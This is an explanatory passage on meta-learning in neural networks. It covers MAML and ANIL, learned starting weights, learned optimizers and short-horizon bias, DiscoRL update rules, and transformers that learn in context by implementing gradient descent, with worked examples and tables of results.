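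Second derivatives take a lot of computation, so Finn and colleagues also tried a first-order version, which drops the bracket and applies the gradient at φ directly to w. This cut computation time by roughly a third. On a photograph-sorting test with one example per class, the first-order version reached 48.1% accuracy, compared with 48.7% for the full method. With five examples per class, both reached about 63%. Finn and colleagues suggest that the results may be so close because the networks they used are almost linear over short distances, which makes the second derivatives close to zero.

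### One weight and two tasks

A learner with a single weight shows how MAML differs from ordinary joint training. The example is a calculation for illustration and does not come from Finn and colleagues. Suppose there are two equally common tasks with the losses

$$L_1(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2, \qquad L_2(w) = \tfrac{3}{2}\,(w-1)^2.$$

The first task is shallow, with curvature 1 and its best weight at 0. The second is steep, with curvature 3 and its best weight at 1. The inner loop takes one step of size 0.3, and training and test examples give the same loss.

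Joint training minimizes the total loss over the weight w before any adaptation. Setting the derivative w + 3(w − 1) to zero gives w = 0.75, which is closer to the steep task's optimum because an error of the same size adds more loss on that task.

MAML looks for the weight with the lowest total loss after the step. On the shallow task, the step multiplies the distance to the answer by 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.7. On the steep task, it multiplies the distance by 1 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.1. The total loss after the step is therefore

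$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.7\,w)^2 + \tfrac{3}{2}\big(0.1\,(w-1)\big)^2,$$

which is lowest where 0.49w + 0.03(w − 1) = 0, at w ≈ 0.058.

| | Joint training, w = 0.75 | MAML, w ≈ 0.058 |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow task, before the step | 0.281 | 0.002 |
| Steep task, before the step | 0.094 | 1.332 |
| Total before the step | 0.375 | 1.334 |
| Shallow task, after the step | 0.138 | 0.001 |
| Steep task, after the step | 0.001 | 0.013 |
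| Total after the step | 0.139 | 0.014 |

Before it adapts, the MAML learner is more than three times worse than the jointly trained one, but after one step it is about ten times better. One step almost solves the steep task from anywhere nearby, so MAML chooses a starting weight that suits the shallow task. The first-order version, which omits second derivatives, settles at w = 0.3, where the total loss after one step is 0.029, so the second derivatives matter in this case.

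The starting point that MAML learns already contains most of the answer to the shallow task, and the inner loop learns the steep one. In a real network with many weights, it's much harder to tell which parts of the answer are in the starting weights and which are learned in the inner loop.

### Fast learning or ready-made features

Finn and colleagues first tested MAML on sine waves of varying height and phase, training a small network to predict a wave from a few of its points. The trained network adapted well from five points. Even when all the points lay in one half of the input range, it could infer the other half of the wave. A network trained on all the waves together overfitted the same points badly. The MAML network also kept improving with further gradient steps, although the outer loop had scored it after only one.

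The photograph test used MiniImagenet, which has 64 classes for meta-training and 24 others for meta-testing. In each task, the network had to tell five new classes apart. With five examples of each class, MAML reached 63.1% accuracy, compared with 49.8% for ordinary fine-tuning of a network trained on the meta-training classes.

Finn and colleagues described two ways that learning the starting weights might work. The weights might already compute features that suit many tasks, so that adapting the last layer is nearly enough. Or they might be especially sensitive, so that small changes to them produce large improvements on each new task. Either would score well on the outer objective, but only the second would mean that the network had become quick to change what it computes.

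Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tried to separate rapid learning from feature reuse in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* Their network had a body of four convolutional layers, which turn an image into features, and a head, the final layer, which turns features into one of five labels. The head always has to adapt, because "label 1" may mean dogs in one task and aeroplanes in the next. (If labels kept the same meaning across tasks, the network could memorise the classes and ignore the examples, a problem that also affects learners with memory.) To test whether the body adapts too, Raghu and colleagues trained the whole network with MAML, then froze some of its layers during the inner loop at meta-testing.

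| Layers frozen at meta-testing | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| First two | 46.4% | 62.6% |
| All four | 46.3% | 61.0% |

Freezing the entire body lowered accuracy by at most about two points. Raghu and colleagues also measured how similar each layer's activity was before and after adaptation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The body's layers scored above 0.9 and the head scored below 0.5. This pattern was already present 10,000 rounds into training.

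They then removed the body's inner loop from training too. The resulting method, ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), scored 61.5% with five examples per class. It did slightly better than MAML on the handwritten characters of the Omniglot dataset and matched or beat it on three simulated movement tasks.

The inner loop helps the outer loop find good features, even if it then barely changes them. Raghu and colleagues found that features from ordinary training on many tasks at once, with no adaptation to each, did worse than the features of an untrained network. MAML achieved accuracy on new classes of photographs, but it did so with fixed features and a small learner on top, not with a network that learns new features quickly.

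The difference between rapid learning and feature reuse matters when the features no longer suit the task. *Meta-ticket* (2022) describes a variant called BOIL, which came out of research into rapid learning in MAML. BOIL beats MAML and ANIL when meta-testing uses a different dataset from meta-training, which suggests that reusing features is a poor strategy there. The benchmarks Raghu and colleagues used mostly drew new tasks from the same dataset as the old ones, so there was little pressure on the outer loop to produce anything other than reusable features.

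### How much the start can replace the architecture

Bencomo and colleagues tested whether a bias that one architecture has by design could be put into the starting weights of another. They meta-trained 430 networks of four kinds with a close relative of MAML. In the hidden-concept experiments described earlier, the meta-trained starting weights removed most of the differences between architectures, whether the networks saw the objects as pictures or as bit strings.

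The Omniglot task from earlier, telling 20 handwritten characters apart, was harder. The test characters came from 20 alphabets that none of the networks had seen. Networks with random starting weights got 200 ordinary steps, and those with trained starting weights got one. For the last column, the outer loop used only the 12 training alphabets from before 500 AD.

| Architecture | Random start | Trained start, all 30 alphabets | Trained start, ancient alphabets only |
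|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 74% | 95% | 90% |
| Transformer | 12% | 90% | 55% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 29% | 75% | 60% |
| LSTM | 8% | 26% | 11% |

With all 30 alphabets, the transformer almost caught up with the convolutional network, which it had trailed by more than 60 points. The LSTM remained far behind. With only the ancient alphabets, the transformer lost 34 points and the convolutional network lost five. The convolutional network's assumptions about images are built into its design, so they stay the same whatever the outer loop trains on. The transformer had to learn its assumptions from the training tasks, and they held less well when those tasks were narrower.

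The number of alphabets seems to matter less than which ones they are. Training on five European alphabets gave scores almost as good as training on all 30. This comparison needs some caution because the reported accuracies of the transformer and the multilayer perceptron are identical to three decimal places for the European, Middle Eastern and full training sets, which would be a surprising coincidence.

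In the remainder task, the learned starts remained useful for new divisors within the training range, but all of them failed on divisors larger than any in training, as described earlier. When Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained on odd divisors and tested on even ones in the same range, the learned starts had squared errors between 0.8 and 2.5, while random starts given ten steps had errors between about 5 and 35.

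An LSTM that received the numbers as bits had the smallest error of any learner on divisors inside the training range, about 0.03 with 20 examples, but the largest on those outside it, about 99. Showing it a noisy value for every number in the domain raised the latter error to about 113. When the same kind of network was trained for ten steps from random starting weights, its error fell from 46 to 22 as the number of examples increased. So the outer loop produced quick learning only on familiar functions.

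### Trying to install a chosen bias

In those experiments, the designers chose the tasks and accepted whatever bias resulted. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to give a network a specific bias, the preference for simple grammatical rules found in a Bayesian model by Yang and Piantadosi. That model can learn a formal language (a set of strings defined by a rule such as "one or more copies of AB") from about ten examples, but it is too slow to apply to a large body of real text.

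They expressed the preference as a probability distribution over formal languages, in which languages with short definitions are more likely. They then drew many languages from it and used MAML to train the starting weights of an LSTM, treating each language as one task. Because the outer loop fits the learner to its task distribution, they expected the network to acquire the same preference.

On 56 languages that the outer loop had not used, the network learned from about as few examples as the Bayesian model. The same network with an ordinary start needed about ten times as many. It was also much faster, taking at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian model took up to seven days. McCoy and Griffiths then trained the network on 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents had spoken to their children. It did better than a standard network on some aspects of grammar,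 including recursion, where a phrase contains another of the same kind. (A comment titled *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?* disputes that these simulations show rapid learning of English.)

This work, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, looks like the clearest case of a designer getting the intended bias, but two groups have since argued that the network acquired something else.

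Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, tested whether the simplicity of the training languages mattered. They built 5,000 formal languages ranging widely in complexity and varied how often the outer loop drew the simple ones. A network trained mostly on complex languages learned simple rules from little data about as well as one trained more often on simple languages. It should have done worse if networks were learning to prefer simplicity from the training languages.

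They also meta-trained networks on a single language, assigning its symbols at random in each episode. For some languages, training on just one helped as much as training on all 5,000, even though a learner that had absorbed this task distribution as its prior would expect that one language every time and should fail on others. The languages that helped were those that require a mechanism such as a counter. In the language AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on, for example, the network has to track how many As it has seen. When Goodale and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a type of network that has trouble counting, the benefit disappeared. They conclude that the starting weights contained reusable parts, not a general preference for simplicity.

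In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) object to calling the learned starting weights a prior. A Bayesian prior is a distribution over all the hypotheses, and it affects the learner's objective throughout learning. A starting point is only one hypothesis, and when the network later learns a language, its objective is the ordinary prediction loss.

McCoy and Griffiths could reply with a proof by Grant and colleagues (2018), which they cite, that MAML can be read as estimating a prior. The one-weight example shows the idea. After k steps on a task with curvature a and best weight c, the learner is at

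$$\phi = r^{k}\,w + (1 - r^{k})\,c, \qquad \text{where } r = 1 - \alpha a.$$

This is a weighted average of the start and the answer, and a Bayesian with a bell-shaped prior centred on w would also reach such an average. On the shallow task, the start has a weight of 70% after one step but only 3% after ten. Unlike a Bayesian's prior, which loses influence only as more data arrive, the start loses influence with every step, even on the same data. The number of steps is therefore a part of the bias that someone has to choose.

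Well and colleagues tested this on one of the published networks. McCoy and Griffiths had trained it on each new language for 6 to 15 passes through the examples, depending on the number of examples. When Well and colleagues continued training to 55 passes, the network's loss on new strings rose, most clearly for languages with many different valid strings. A Bayesian learner would normally resist this kind of overfitting.

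They also criticised the original test for considering only the 25 most frequent strings of each language. On the counting language above, the network got a perfect score after training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 As in a row. But it ended strings correctly only up to 38 As, and ended every longer string too early. With 100,000 training strings, the limit rose to 45 As. The Bayesian model learns the exact rule, which works at any length.

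The network still did more than memorise, since after training on just ten strings, none with more than four As, it handled strings with up to 51. This fits Goodale and colleagues' account well if the starting weights contain a slightly inaccurate counter. The designers got the fast learning they wanted, at least for short strings and short training, but the network probably lacks the general preference for simple rules that was supposed to explain it.

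### Starting weights from simulated evolution

Biological evolution also shapes where learning starts, without computing any gradients. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, imitated this with a method they call evolutionary conditioning. In each generation, they copied a population of networks, trained the copies on a task by gradient descent, and then scored their performance. The best-scoring networks became parents, and each child inherited a parent's weights from before training, with random noise added. As in MAML, the outer loop changes only the starting weights and judges them by performance after learning.

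On a pole-balancing task, after 2,000 generations, the conditioned network kept the pole up for an average of 5.3 of a possible 1,000 time steps, which was not statistically different from the 6.9 steps of an untrained network. However, its choices between left and right agreed with those of successful networks somewhat more often than chance.

The clearer result came from a second task, in which a network learned facts about plants and animals, such as "a canary can fly". Across 4,000 generations, the network's error before training stayed flat or rose, but the number of training passes it needed to reach a set standard fell from 1,597 to 148. The MAML start in the one-weight example also scores poorly before adaptation and well after it.

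The conditioned networks did learn faster, which is what the selection rewarded. But Midler and Pan Vazquez used the same facts for evolution and the final test, so the experiment cannot show that the networks became quicker at learning anything new. Evolution could have produced the same result by making only those particular facts easier to learn. The researchers chose small problems so they could study the networks closely, and they leave broader tests to future work.

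It is a little surprising that the networks still needed to learn when they had only one fixed task. *How to Shift Bias* discusses the Baldwin effect, the influence of learning during a lifetime on evolution. It compares a weak bias to learning and a strong bias to instinct, and predicts that under certain conditions a system that adjusts its own bias will gradually move from a weak bias to a strong one. The reused features that Raghu and colleagues found look like the result of this shift. If the same features help on every task, the outer loop can learn them once instead of leaving the inner loop to learn them each time.

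### After the first task

All of these experiments return the learner to its trained start before each new task, which is no use for lifelong adaptation. In the one-weight example, suppose the MAML learner takes a step on the steep task, which moves its weight to 0.91, and then starts the shallow task from there. After one step on the shallow task, its loss is 0.20, compared with 0.0008 from its trained start and 0.14 even from the jointly trained start.

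In a real network, useful features could last longer than this, because a few inner-loop steps barely change the body. Freezing the body, as ANIL does within each task, would preserve the features indefinitely, but the network could then never learn better ones.

A designer can instead have the outer loop score the learner on a whole sequence of tasks, as later work on starting representations that resist forgetting does. This favors starting weights that still help after several tasks. Even so, the starting weights are set only once, at the beginning, and the update rule acts at every step after that.

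## Learning the update rule

An outer loop can also train the update rule, in the hope of finding one that trains networks better than any rule people have designed. But the outer loop can usually score only short training runs, because long ones take too much compute. A rule that does well in short runs may be slow or even fail completely in long ones.

### How a learned optimizer works

Plain gradient descent subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient from each weight. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to make updates similar in size whether a weight's gradients are large or small. A learned optimizer replaces these hand-designed formulas with a small neural network.

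Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, describe a standard design. At each step, the small network receives 39 numbers for each weight, including the gradient, the weight's current value, running averages over several timescales and 11 numbers that encode how many steps have passed. It outputs a direction d and a magnitude m, and the weight w changes to

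$$w_{t+1} = w_t - 0.001\, d\, e^{0.001\,m}.$$

The same network updates each of a model's weights separately, so it can train a model of any size. Its own weights, about 2,400 in total, are the meta-parameters θ.

The inner loop is now an entire training run. The outer loop draws a task, uses the learned optimizer to train a fresh model on it for N steps, and adjusts θ to lower the average loss along the way:

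$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} L_{\tau}(w_t)\Big].$$

### Why the scored runs are short

An outer loop can need thousands of adjustments to θ, and each takes at least one training run. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) point out in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that the outer loop therefore takes thousands of times as much compute as a single run. To reduce this, designers cut the runs to perhaps a few hundred steps and hope that the learned rule also works for much longer ones.

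Long runs also produce unstable gradients, as Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022) show for quadratic losses in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*. For an illustrative calculation with a single weight, suppose each step multiplies the weight's distance from its best value by r. If the distance starts at 1 and the curvature is 1, the loss after t steps is ½r²ᵗ, and its derivative with respect to r is t·r²ᵗ⁻¹. After 1,000 steps, this derivative is about 0.000002 if r is 0.99 and about 435 billion if r is 1.01. A small change in the rule can therefore move the outer loop's gradient from almost zero to too large to be useful.

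Many designers therefore estimate the gradient by trial. They nudge θ in a random direction and in the opposite direction, run both versions and compare the losses. Persistent evolution strategies allow the outer loop to do this after a short segment of a run, carrying the accumulated nudges over to the next segment. Huang and colleagues use segments of 50 steps, as does *Celo2* (2026), which introduced one of the optimizers they retrain. Each adjustment then takes less computation, but the designer still has to decide when the whole run ends. Designers commonly draw N between 100 and 2,000, with shorter runs more likely, so that half of all runs end before step 450.

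### Short-horizon bias

Wu and colleagues studied what short runs do to the result in a simple model of training called the noisy quadratic. The loss is a bowl that curves more steeply in some directions than in others. At every step, the gradient comes from a bowl of the right shape whose lowest point has shifted at random, which imitates the noise of estimating a gradient from a small batch of data. If the true lowest point is at zero, a weight with curvature h, noise variance σ² and step size α follows

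$$\mathbb{E}[w_{t+1}^2] = (1-\alpha h)^2\,\mathbb{E}[w_t^2] + (\alpha h \sigma)^2.$$

The first term is the remaining distance from the best value, and the second is newly added noise. Larger steps make faster progress in the shallow directions, where h is small, but add more noise in the steep ones.

Suppose there are two weights, with σ² = 1/h, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment. The steep weight has curvature 1 and starts at its best value. The shallow weight has curvature 0.001 and starts 100 away from its best value. The loss, excluding noise that no optimizer can remove, starts at 5.00. According to the formula, the best constant step size is about 0.012 for 10 steps and about 1.07 for 1,000 steps.

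| Steps taken | Loss with step size 0.012 | Loss with step size 1.07 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.00 | 5.47 |
| 100 | 4.99 | 4.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.88 | 1.16 |

Over the first 10 steps, the larger step size gives a higher loss, because it adds noise to the steep weight and has barely begun to move the shallow one. By step 1,000, it gives a much lower loss. Lowering the step size from 1.07 to 0.1 for the last 20 steps would reduce the final loss further, to about 0.65, because the steep weight settles quickly. An outer loop that scored only the first 10 steps would not learn to use the larger step size or to lower it at the end.

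Wu and colleagues' version had 1,000 directions and ran for 250 steps. They compared a schedule that always minimized the loss one step ahead with one fitted to the loss at the end of the run. The one-step schedule finished with a loss of 63.86, the best fixed setting with 42.19, and the fitted schedule with 4.25. The fitted schedule took large steps for about 50 iterations before reducing their size. The loss in the steep directions hardly fell during those iterations. The one-step schedule does worse only when there is both noise and uneven curvature, but training a neural network usually involves both.

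They found the same bias when they trained a small network to recognise digits. The outer loop chose the initial step size and how fast it should fall. After 20,000 steps, the training loss was more than a thousand times higher with a schedule fitted to the first 100 steps than with one fitted to all 20,000. The difference in classification errors was smaller.

The failure arose because the designers wanted good performance over a long run but scored a short one, as with the bandit agents that never explored. The outer loop was not at fault. Wu and colleagues gave it much more computation than would be practical, and it appears to have found the best schedule for the horizon it was given. They warn against relying on a weak outer loop, which may get stuck on settings that happen to work, because improving it would then make the results worse.

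A learned optimizer can have this bias even without an explicit step size, because its weights can encode a schedule of shrinking steps. Having the step count as an input makes this easy. After the training lifetime, the step count takes values that never occurred in training, so the optimizer's behaviour may be hard to predict.

### Building stability into the rule

A learned optimizer can also fail in the opposite way, by taking steps so large or in such poor directions that training diverges. Harrison and colleagues found that an optimizer trained on runs of 2,000 steps could diverge when run for longer. They changed the form of the update to make divergence less likely, whatever the outer loop learned.

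They analysed a rule whose step is the gradient multiplied by α + P, where α is a fixed, hand-designed part and P is the learned part. In a direction with curvature h, the weight does not move away from its best value as long as

$$0 \le (\alpha + P)\,h \le 2.$$

If P is negative, the learned part pushes the weight uphill, and a positive α can compensate. If the sum of α and P is too large, the weight jumps past its best value and lands farther from it on the other side. Adding α brings the sum closer to this upper limit, so the learned part has to stay small.

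The STAR optimizer applies these lessons to a very small network of 197 weights. It adds a hand-designed term based on Adam and a related method, and the network can change the size of this term but not reverse its direction. A penalty on large values of θ keeps the learned part small. STAR also divides the learned part by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which helps keep its steps reasonable on unfamiliar tasks.

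STAR remained stable for almost a hundred times as many steps as in the runs it was trained on. Its outer-loop training used only one task, in which a small network learned to classify pictures of clothing, but it could then train a transformer with 175 times as many parameters for five times as many steps. The same optimizer without the changes diverged on all four of the unfamiliar tasks that Harrison and colleagues highlight. With a well-chosen penalty, STAR did about as well as a tuned Adam and occasionally much better.

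This is strong evidence that a designer can make a learned optimizer more stable without longer scored runs. But stability is a much weaker property than good long-run performance. The condition above also holds when α + P is zero and the model never learns, and for the step size of 0.012 that made almost no progress in 1,000 steps. Harrison and colleagues also caution that always moving downhill guarantees success only on simple, bowl-shaped losses, and that it is unclear how closely the losses of neural networks resemble these.

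### Training on the later part of a run

Huang and colleagues instead changed which steps the outer loop scores. They argue that starting every run from random weights wastes effort, because the optimizer soon learns to handle the early steps but usually fails at later ones. Their method, ELO, saves the model's state at the point of lowest loss in each run. The next run starts from that state with 80% probability and from random weights otherwise. No single run is longer than 2,000 steps, but a chain of resumed runs can go much further. Raising the probability of resuming from 10% to 90% increased the latest step reached from about 5,000 to about 91,000.

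Starting so often from difficult states made the outer loop unstable, because the optimizer met them before it had learned to make reliable updates. ELO therefore also trains it to imitate an expert, a hand-designed optimizer that proposes its own update at every step. If s is the fraction of outer-loop training completed so far, the model moves to

$$w_{n+1} = (1-s)\,w_{n+1}^{\text{expert}} + s\,w_{n+1}^{\text{learned}},$$

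and the outer loop minimizes

$$(1-s)\,L^{\text{imitation}} + s\,L^{\text{task}}.$$

The imitation loss gives 70% of its weight to the difference in direction between the expert's update and the learned optimizer's, and 30% to the difference in size. At the start, the expert controls the whole run and the learned optimizer only imitates it. By the end, only the task loss counts, so the learned optimizer can outperform the expert.

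The training tasks were small, using four image datasets shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels and a model with a single hidden layer of 32 units. Outer-loop training took less than seven hours on one H100 graphics processor. VeLO, an earlier learned optimizer, was trained on runs of up to 200,000 steps over a large and varied set of tasks, according to *Celo2*.

Huang and colleagues then used the learned optimizers to train much larger models. In runs of 18,000 to 19,000 steps on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, the ELO-trained version of Celo2 reached a lower loss than both AdamW (a common variant of Adam) and Muon (a newer hand-designed optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole). On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the ELO-trained version improved on the original Celo2, but Muon reached the lowest loss.

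The wins over Muon call for some caution. Huang and colleagues chose the resume probability partly by results on the 124-million-parameter model and compared experts on the 30-million-parameter one. They did not use the largest model for these choices, and Muon won on that model. The choices may have favored the smaller models, or the learned optimizer may work less well at larger scale. Huang and colleagues report that their optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones, and they have not yet tried outer-loop training on larger tasks.

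They also tested the parts of ELO separately on the smallest language model. Resuming runs without an expert performed poorly. The expert alone gave a large improvement, and adding resumed runs helped further, especially late in training, as expected if resuming reduces failures in long runs.

But ELO still needs some hand design for long training runs. Every optimizer in the language tests followed a standard schedule that lowers the step size during training, and Huang and colleagues tuned the schedule's overall scale for each optimizer. That schedule supplies some of the long-run behaviour that Wu and colleagues found could not be learned from short runs.

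### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards, and its update rule has to determine what it should predict and which actions it should make more likely. People have usually designed such rules around value functions, which estimate future reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) described it as an open question whether an automated search could find alternatives to such basic concepts.

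A later project, DiscoRL, searched over a broad class of rules (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*). A network receives an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for the agent's action probabilities and predictions. The agent adjusts its weights by gradient descent to move toward these targets. Some of the predictions have no meaning assigned in advance, so the outer loop can determine what is useful to predict. The outer loop trains many agents in parallel, each in its own environment, and computes how a change in the rule would have changed their rewards. Some of the resulting predictions concerned upcoming large rewards and how varied the agent's future actions would be.

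Oh and colleagues trained a rule called Disco57 on 57 Atari games and tested it on two collections of environments outside its training set, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which were not used to train either rule. They report that DiscoRL beat the best existing methods or was competitive with them on several benchmarks. It also worked for agents that were larger and had more data than those used in outer-loop training.

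Transfer improved as the training environments became more numerous, diverse and complex, and as the agents gathered more total experience. This fits the earlier experiments with starting weights, where narrower training tasks usually gave worse transfer. But Disco103 was trained on both more environments and harder ones than Disco57, so we can't tell from comparing the two rules which of these mattered more.

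A small independent test gave more mixed results. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used Disco103 to train small agents on six games and compared it with DQN, a well-known hand-designed algorithm. Disco103 had a higher average score on two games and a lower one on four. The test was hard for Disco103 because these agents had only 4 million steps to learn, whereas those in its outer-loop training had between 20 and 200 million. The agents also received short lists of numbers instead of the images used in the original training.

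Gaspard also trained a new rule on 16 artificial games, each made from random neural networks. On four new games from the same generator, agents using this rule closed an average of 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. On all six human-designed games, they beat random play but did worse than DQN. The artificial games always lasted 128 steps and gave a reward at every step, so they may have given little practice in pursuing distant goals. Gaspard's budget was also far smaller than DiscoRL's, so the narrow range of games may not be the only reason for the weak transfer.

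The length of a test can also change which rule looks better. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) simultaneously trained pairs of agents to navigate together. After about 131,000 steps, Disco103 ranked below a standard hand-designed method, but after eight times as many steps, it ranked above that method. In the shorter test, the team's score with Disco103 rose by 1.07, yet the trained agent did slightly worse than it had before training when Luo and Li paired it with its partner's untrained version. The team's improvement therefore didn't show that this agent had learned a skill it could use with other partners.

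### Built-in form and trained behaviour

Huang and colleagues' image tests compare, fairly directly, building a property into a learned optimizer's design with instilling it through training. Celo2 builds on the simple 39-input design mainly by adding a fixed operation that evens out each matrix update, somewhat as Muon does. ELO leaves an optimizer's form unchanged and trains it differently. The table gives the accuracy of two image classifiers, a convolutional network and a transformer, after 50,000 training steps with each optimizer.

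| Optimizer | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple design, usual outer-loop training | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Simple design, ELO training | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2, usual outer-loop training | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2, ELO training | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |

On the transformer, better form added about 44 points and better training about 43, but combining them added at most 1.2 points over either alone. Either can apparently fix most of the simple design's problems, so a designer who knows which form helps should probably build it in first, because the outer loop then doesn't have to learn it.

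A built-in property also still applies after the training lifetime ends. The limits on STAR's steps are the same at step 100,000 as at step 1, although they guarantee stability only where the quadratic model is a good description. Nothing similar ensures that a trained property holds outside the runs that the outer loop scored. But designers can only build in what they can specify, while training produced DiscoRL's predictions without anyone having to specify them in advance.

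Lifelong adaptation is difficult both to build into an update rule and to train for. Harrison and colleagues could reduce stability to a simple inequality, but it is hard to see an equivalent for remaining able to learn, even though some newer rules are meant to preserve plasticity. To train for it, the outer loop would have to score runs long enough for plasticity to decline, and such long runs take the most compute and have the least stable gradients. The learned optimizers above also trained a fresh model on one unchanging task in each run, so their scores did not reward rules that could keep a model learning through a long series of different tasks.

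## Learners that adapt through memory, and the tasks that shape them

An outer loop can also train a network to learn in context, using a memory of past examples. The network's fixed weights carry out the update rule, so nobody has to write one. But the network may instead find a way to score well without learning from its examples. Which of these happens depends largely on the training tasks.

### How a network with fixed weights can learn

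Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell described the basic design in *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent* (2001). At each step t, a recurrent network such as an LSTM receives a new input xₜ and the correct answer to the previous input, yₜ₋₁. It updates its memory m and makes a prediction:

$$m_t = f_\theta(m_{t-1},\, x_t,\, y_{t-1}), \qquad \hat{y}_t = g_\theta(m_t).$$

The answer arrives one step late so that the network cannot copy it. All the examples in an episode come from the same task. The outer loop adjusts θ and clears the memory m only between episodes, so any learning within an episode must happen through m.

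RL² (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) extended this design to reinforcement learning. Like Lange and Sprekeler's bandit agents, the network receives its previous action and reward at each step. It keeps its memory across attempts at the same task, so it can try something in one attempt and use the result in the next.

A transformer keeps a record of every earlier item in its context, whereas an LSTM has to compress them into a memory of fixed size. This difference in memory seems to matter a lot. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, trained several architectures with different amounts of memory. Those with equally large memories learned about equally well, even when they had very different numbers of weights.

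### Gradient descent without changing a weight

One procedure that fixed weights can carry out is gradient descent. Suppose the context contains two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the learner fits a line y = wx, starting from w = 0. If the loss is half the summed squared error,

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2,$$

then the gradient at w = 0 is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10. A step of size 0.1 moves w to 1.0, so the learner predicts 3.0 for a new input of 3. The correct answer is 6, but one step has taken the prediction halfway there.

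A transformer's attention layer can compute the same prediction without storing w anywhere. The layer gives each item a key, a value and a query, and the match between a query and a key determines how much of the corresponding value enters the result. Let each example's key be its input and its value be 0.1 times its label, and let the query be the new input. Linear attention multiplies each value by the product of key and query, then adds the results:

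$$0.1 \times 2 \times (1 \times 3) + 0.1 \times 4 \times (2 \times 3) = 0.6 + 2.4 = 3.0.$$

Gradient descent adds up the examples to get a weight, then multiplies that weight by the new input. Attention gets the same total by multiplying each example by the new input first and then adding the results.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, prove that this works for any number of examples and for inputs with many dimensions. (They average the loss over the examples, so the step above would have size 0.2 in their notation.) Stacking layers gives more steps. The first layer can also subtract its own predictions, 1 and 2, from the stored labels, which leaves errors of 1 and 2. A second layer of the same kind then adds 0.1 × (1 × 1 + 2 × 2) = 0.5 to the implied weight, and a third adds 0.25.

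A linear attention layer that can carry out a step of gradient descent might still learn to do something else. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single such layer on regression tasks, each with ten examples and a new hidden function. The trained layer had the same error as one step of gradient descent with the best step size, and its predictions were almost identical. After a correction for scale, its weights also matched those built by hand to carry out that step. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of this kind cannot do better, which helps explain why training produces this solution.

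The outer loop also learns a step size suited to the training inputs. If the inputs and labels in the example were three times larger, the right line would still be y = 2x, but a step of size 0.1 would take w from 0 to 9. In von Oswald and colleagues' tests, the errors of both the trained layer and gradient descent with the tuned step size rose quickly when the inputs covered a wider range than in training. A learned learner can therefore carry out a well-known general algorithm and still work only on data similar to its training data.

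Networks with two or five layers did better than plain gradient descent with as many steps as the network had layers. Their behaviour matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs between steps to even out the curvature of the loss. When ordinary layers came before the attention layer, the network could fit sine waves by computing features and then, in effect, adjusting a linear model on top of them. This resembles the fixed features and small adaptable head that Raghu and colleagues found in MAML.

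These are small networks trained on regression problems without noise. Standard attention also includes a normalising step, softmax, and the match to gradient descent was worse with it. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their account to explain only part of how larger transformers learn in context. They call their trained networks mesa-optimizers because the networks themselves reduce a loss, although here that loss is only the squared error on the examples in the context.

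### A different order of learning

Ordinary networks learn some patterns in their data long before others. In *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, Rabinowitz (2019) tested whether LSTMs trained over many tasks do the same, since an outer loop that uses gradient descent might pass on the biases of gradient descent.

He used three kinds of task for which the order in which ordinary networks learn the parts was already known. In linear regression, they first learn the strongest directions of the function, meaning the independent parts that contribute most to its output. For functions made of five waves, they learn low frequencies first. The third task was a game with five contexts, each with one action that usually earns a reward. Learning the action for one context makes an ordinary network choose it in the others too, so it rarely tries the actions that would work there.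 The table gives the learning time for the slow part of each task as a multiple of the time for the fast part.

| Slow part compared with fast part | Ordinary network | Learned learner |
|---|---|---|
| Direction 50 times weaker | 9 | 1.05 |
| Highest of five frequencies compared with the lowest | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Fifth context learned compared with the first | about 400 | 4.3 |

The learned learners learned almost everything at once, and in linear regression they needed about a thousand times less data. Architecture does not explain the difference in learning order. When Rabinowitz trained the same kind of LSTM on a single regression problem in the ordinary way, it again learned the strong directions first.

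The training tasks explain it better. Every function in the wave tasks contained all five frequencies at equal strength, so a learner that knew this would have no reason to learn the high ones later. Rabinowitz calculated what ideal Bayesian learners with the right priors would do in the two regression tasks, and found that they would also learn all the parts together.

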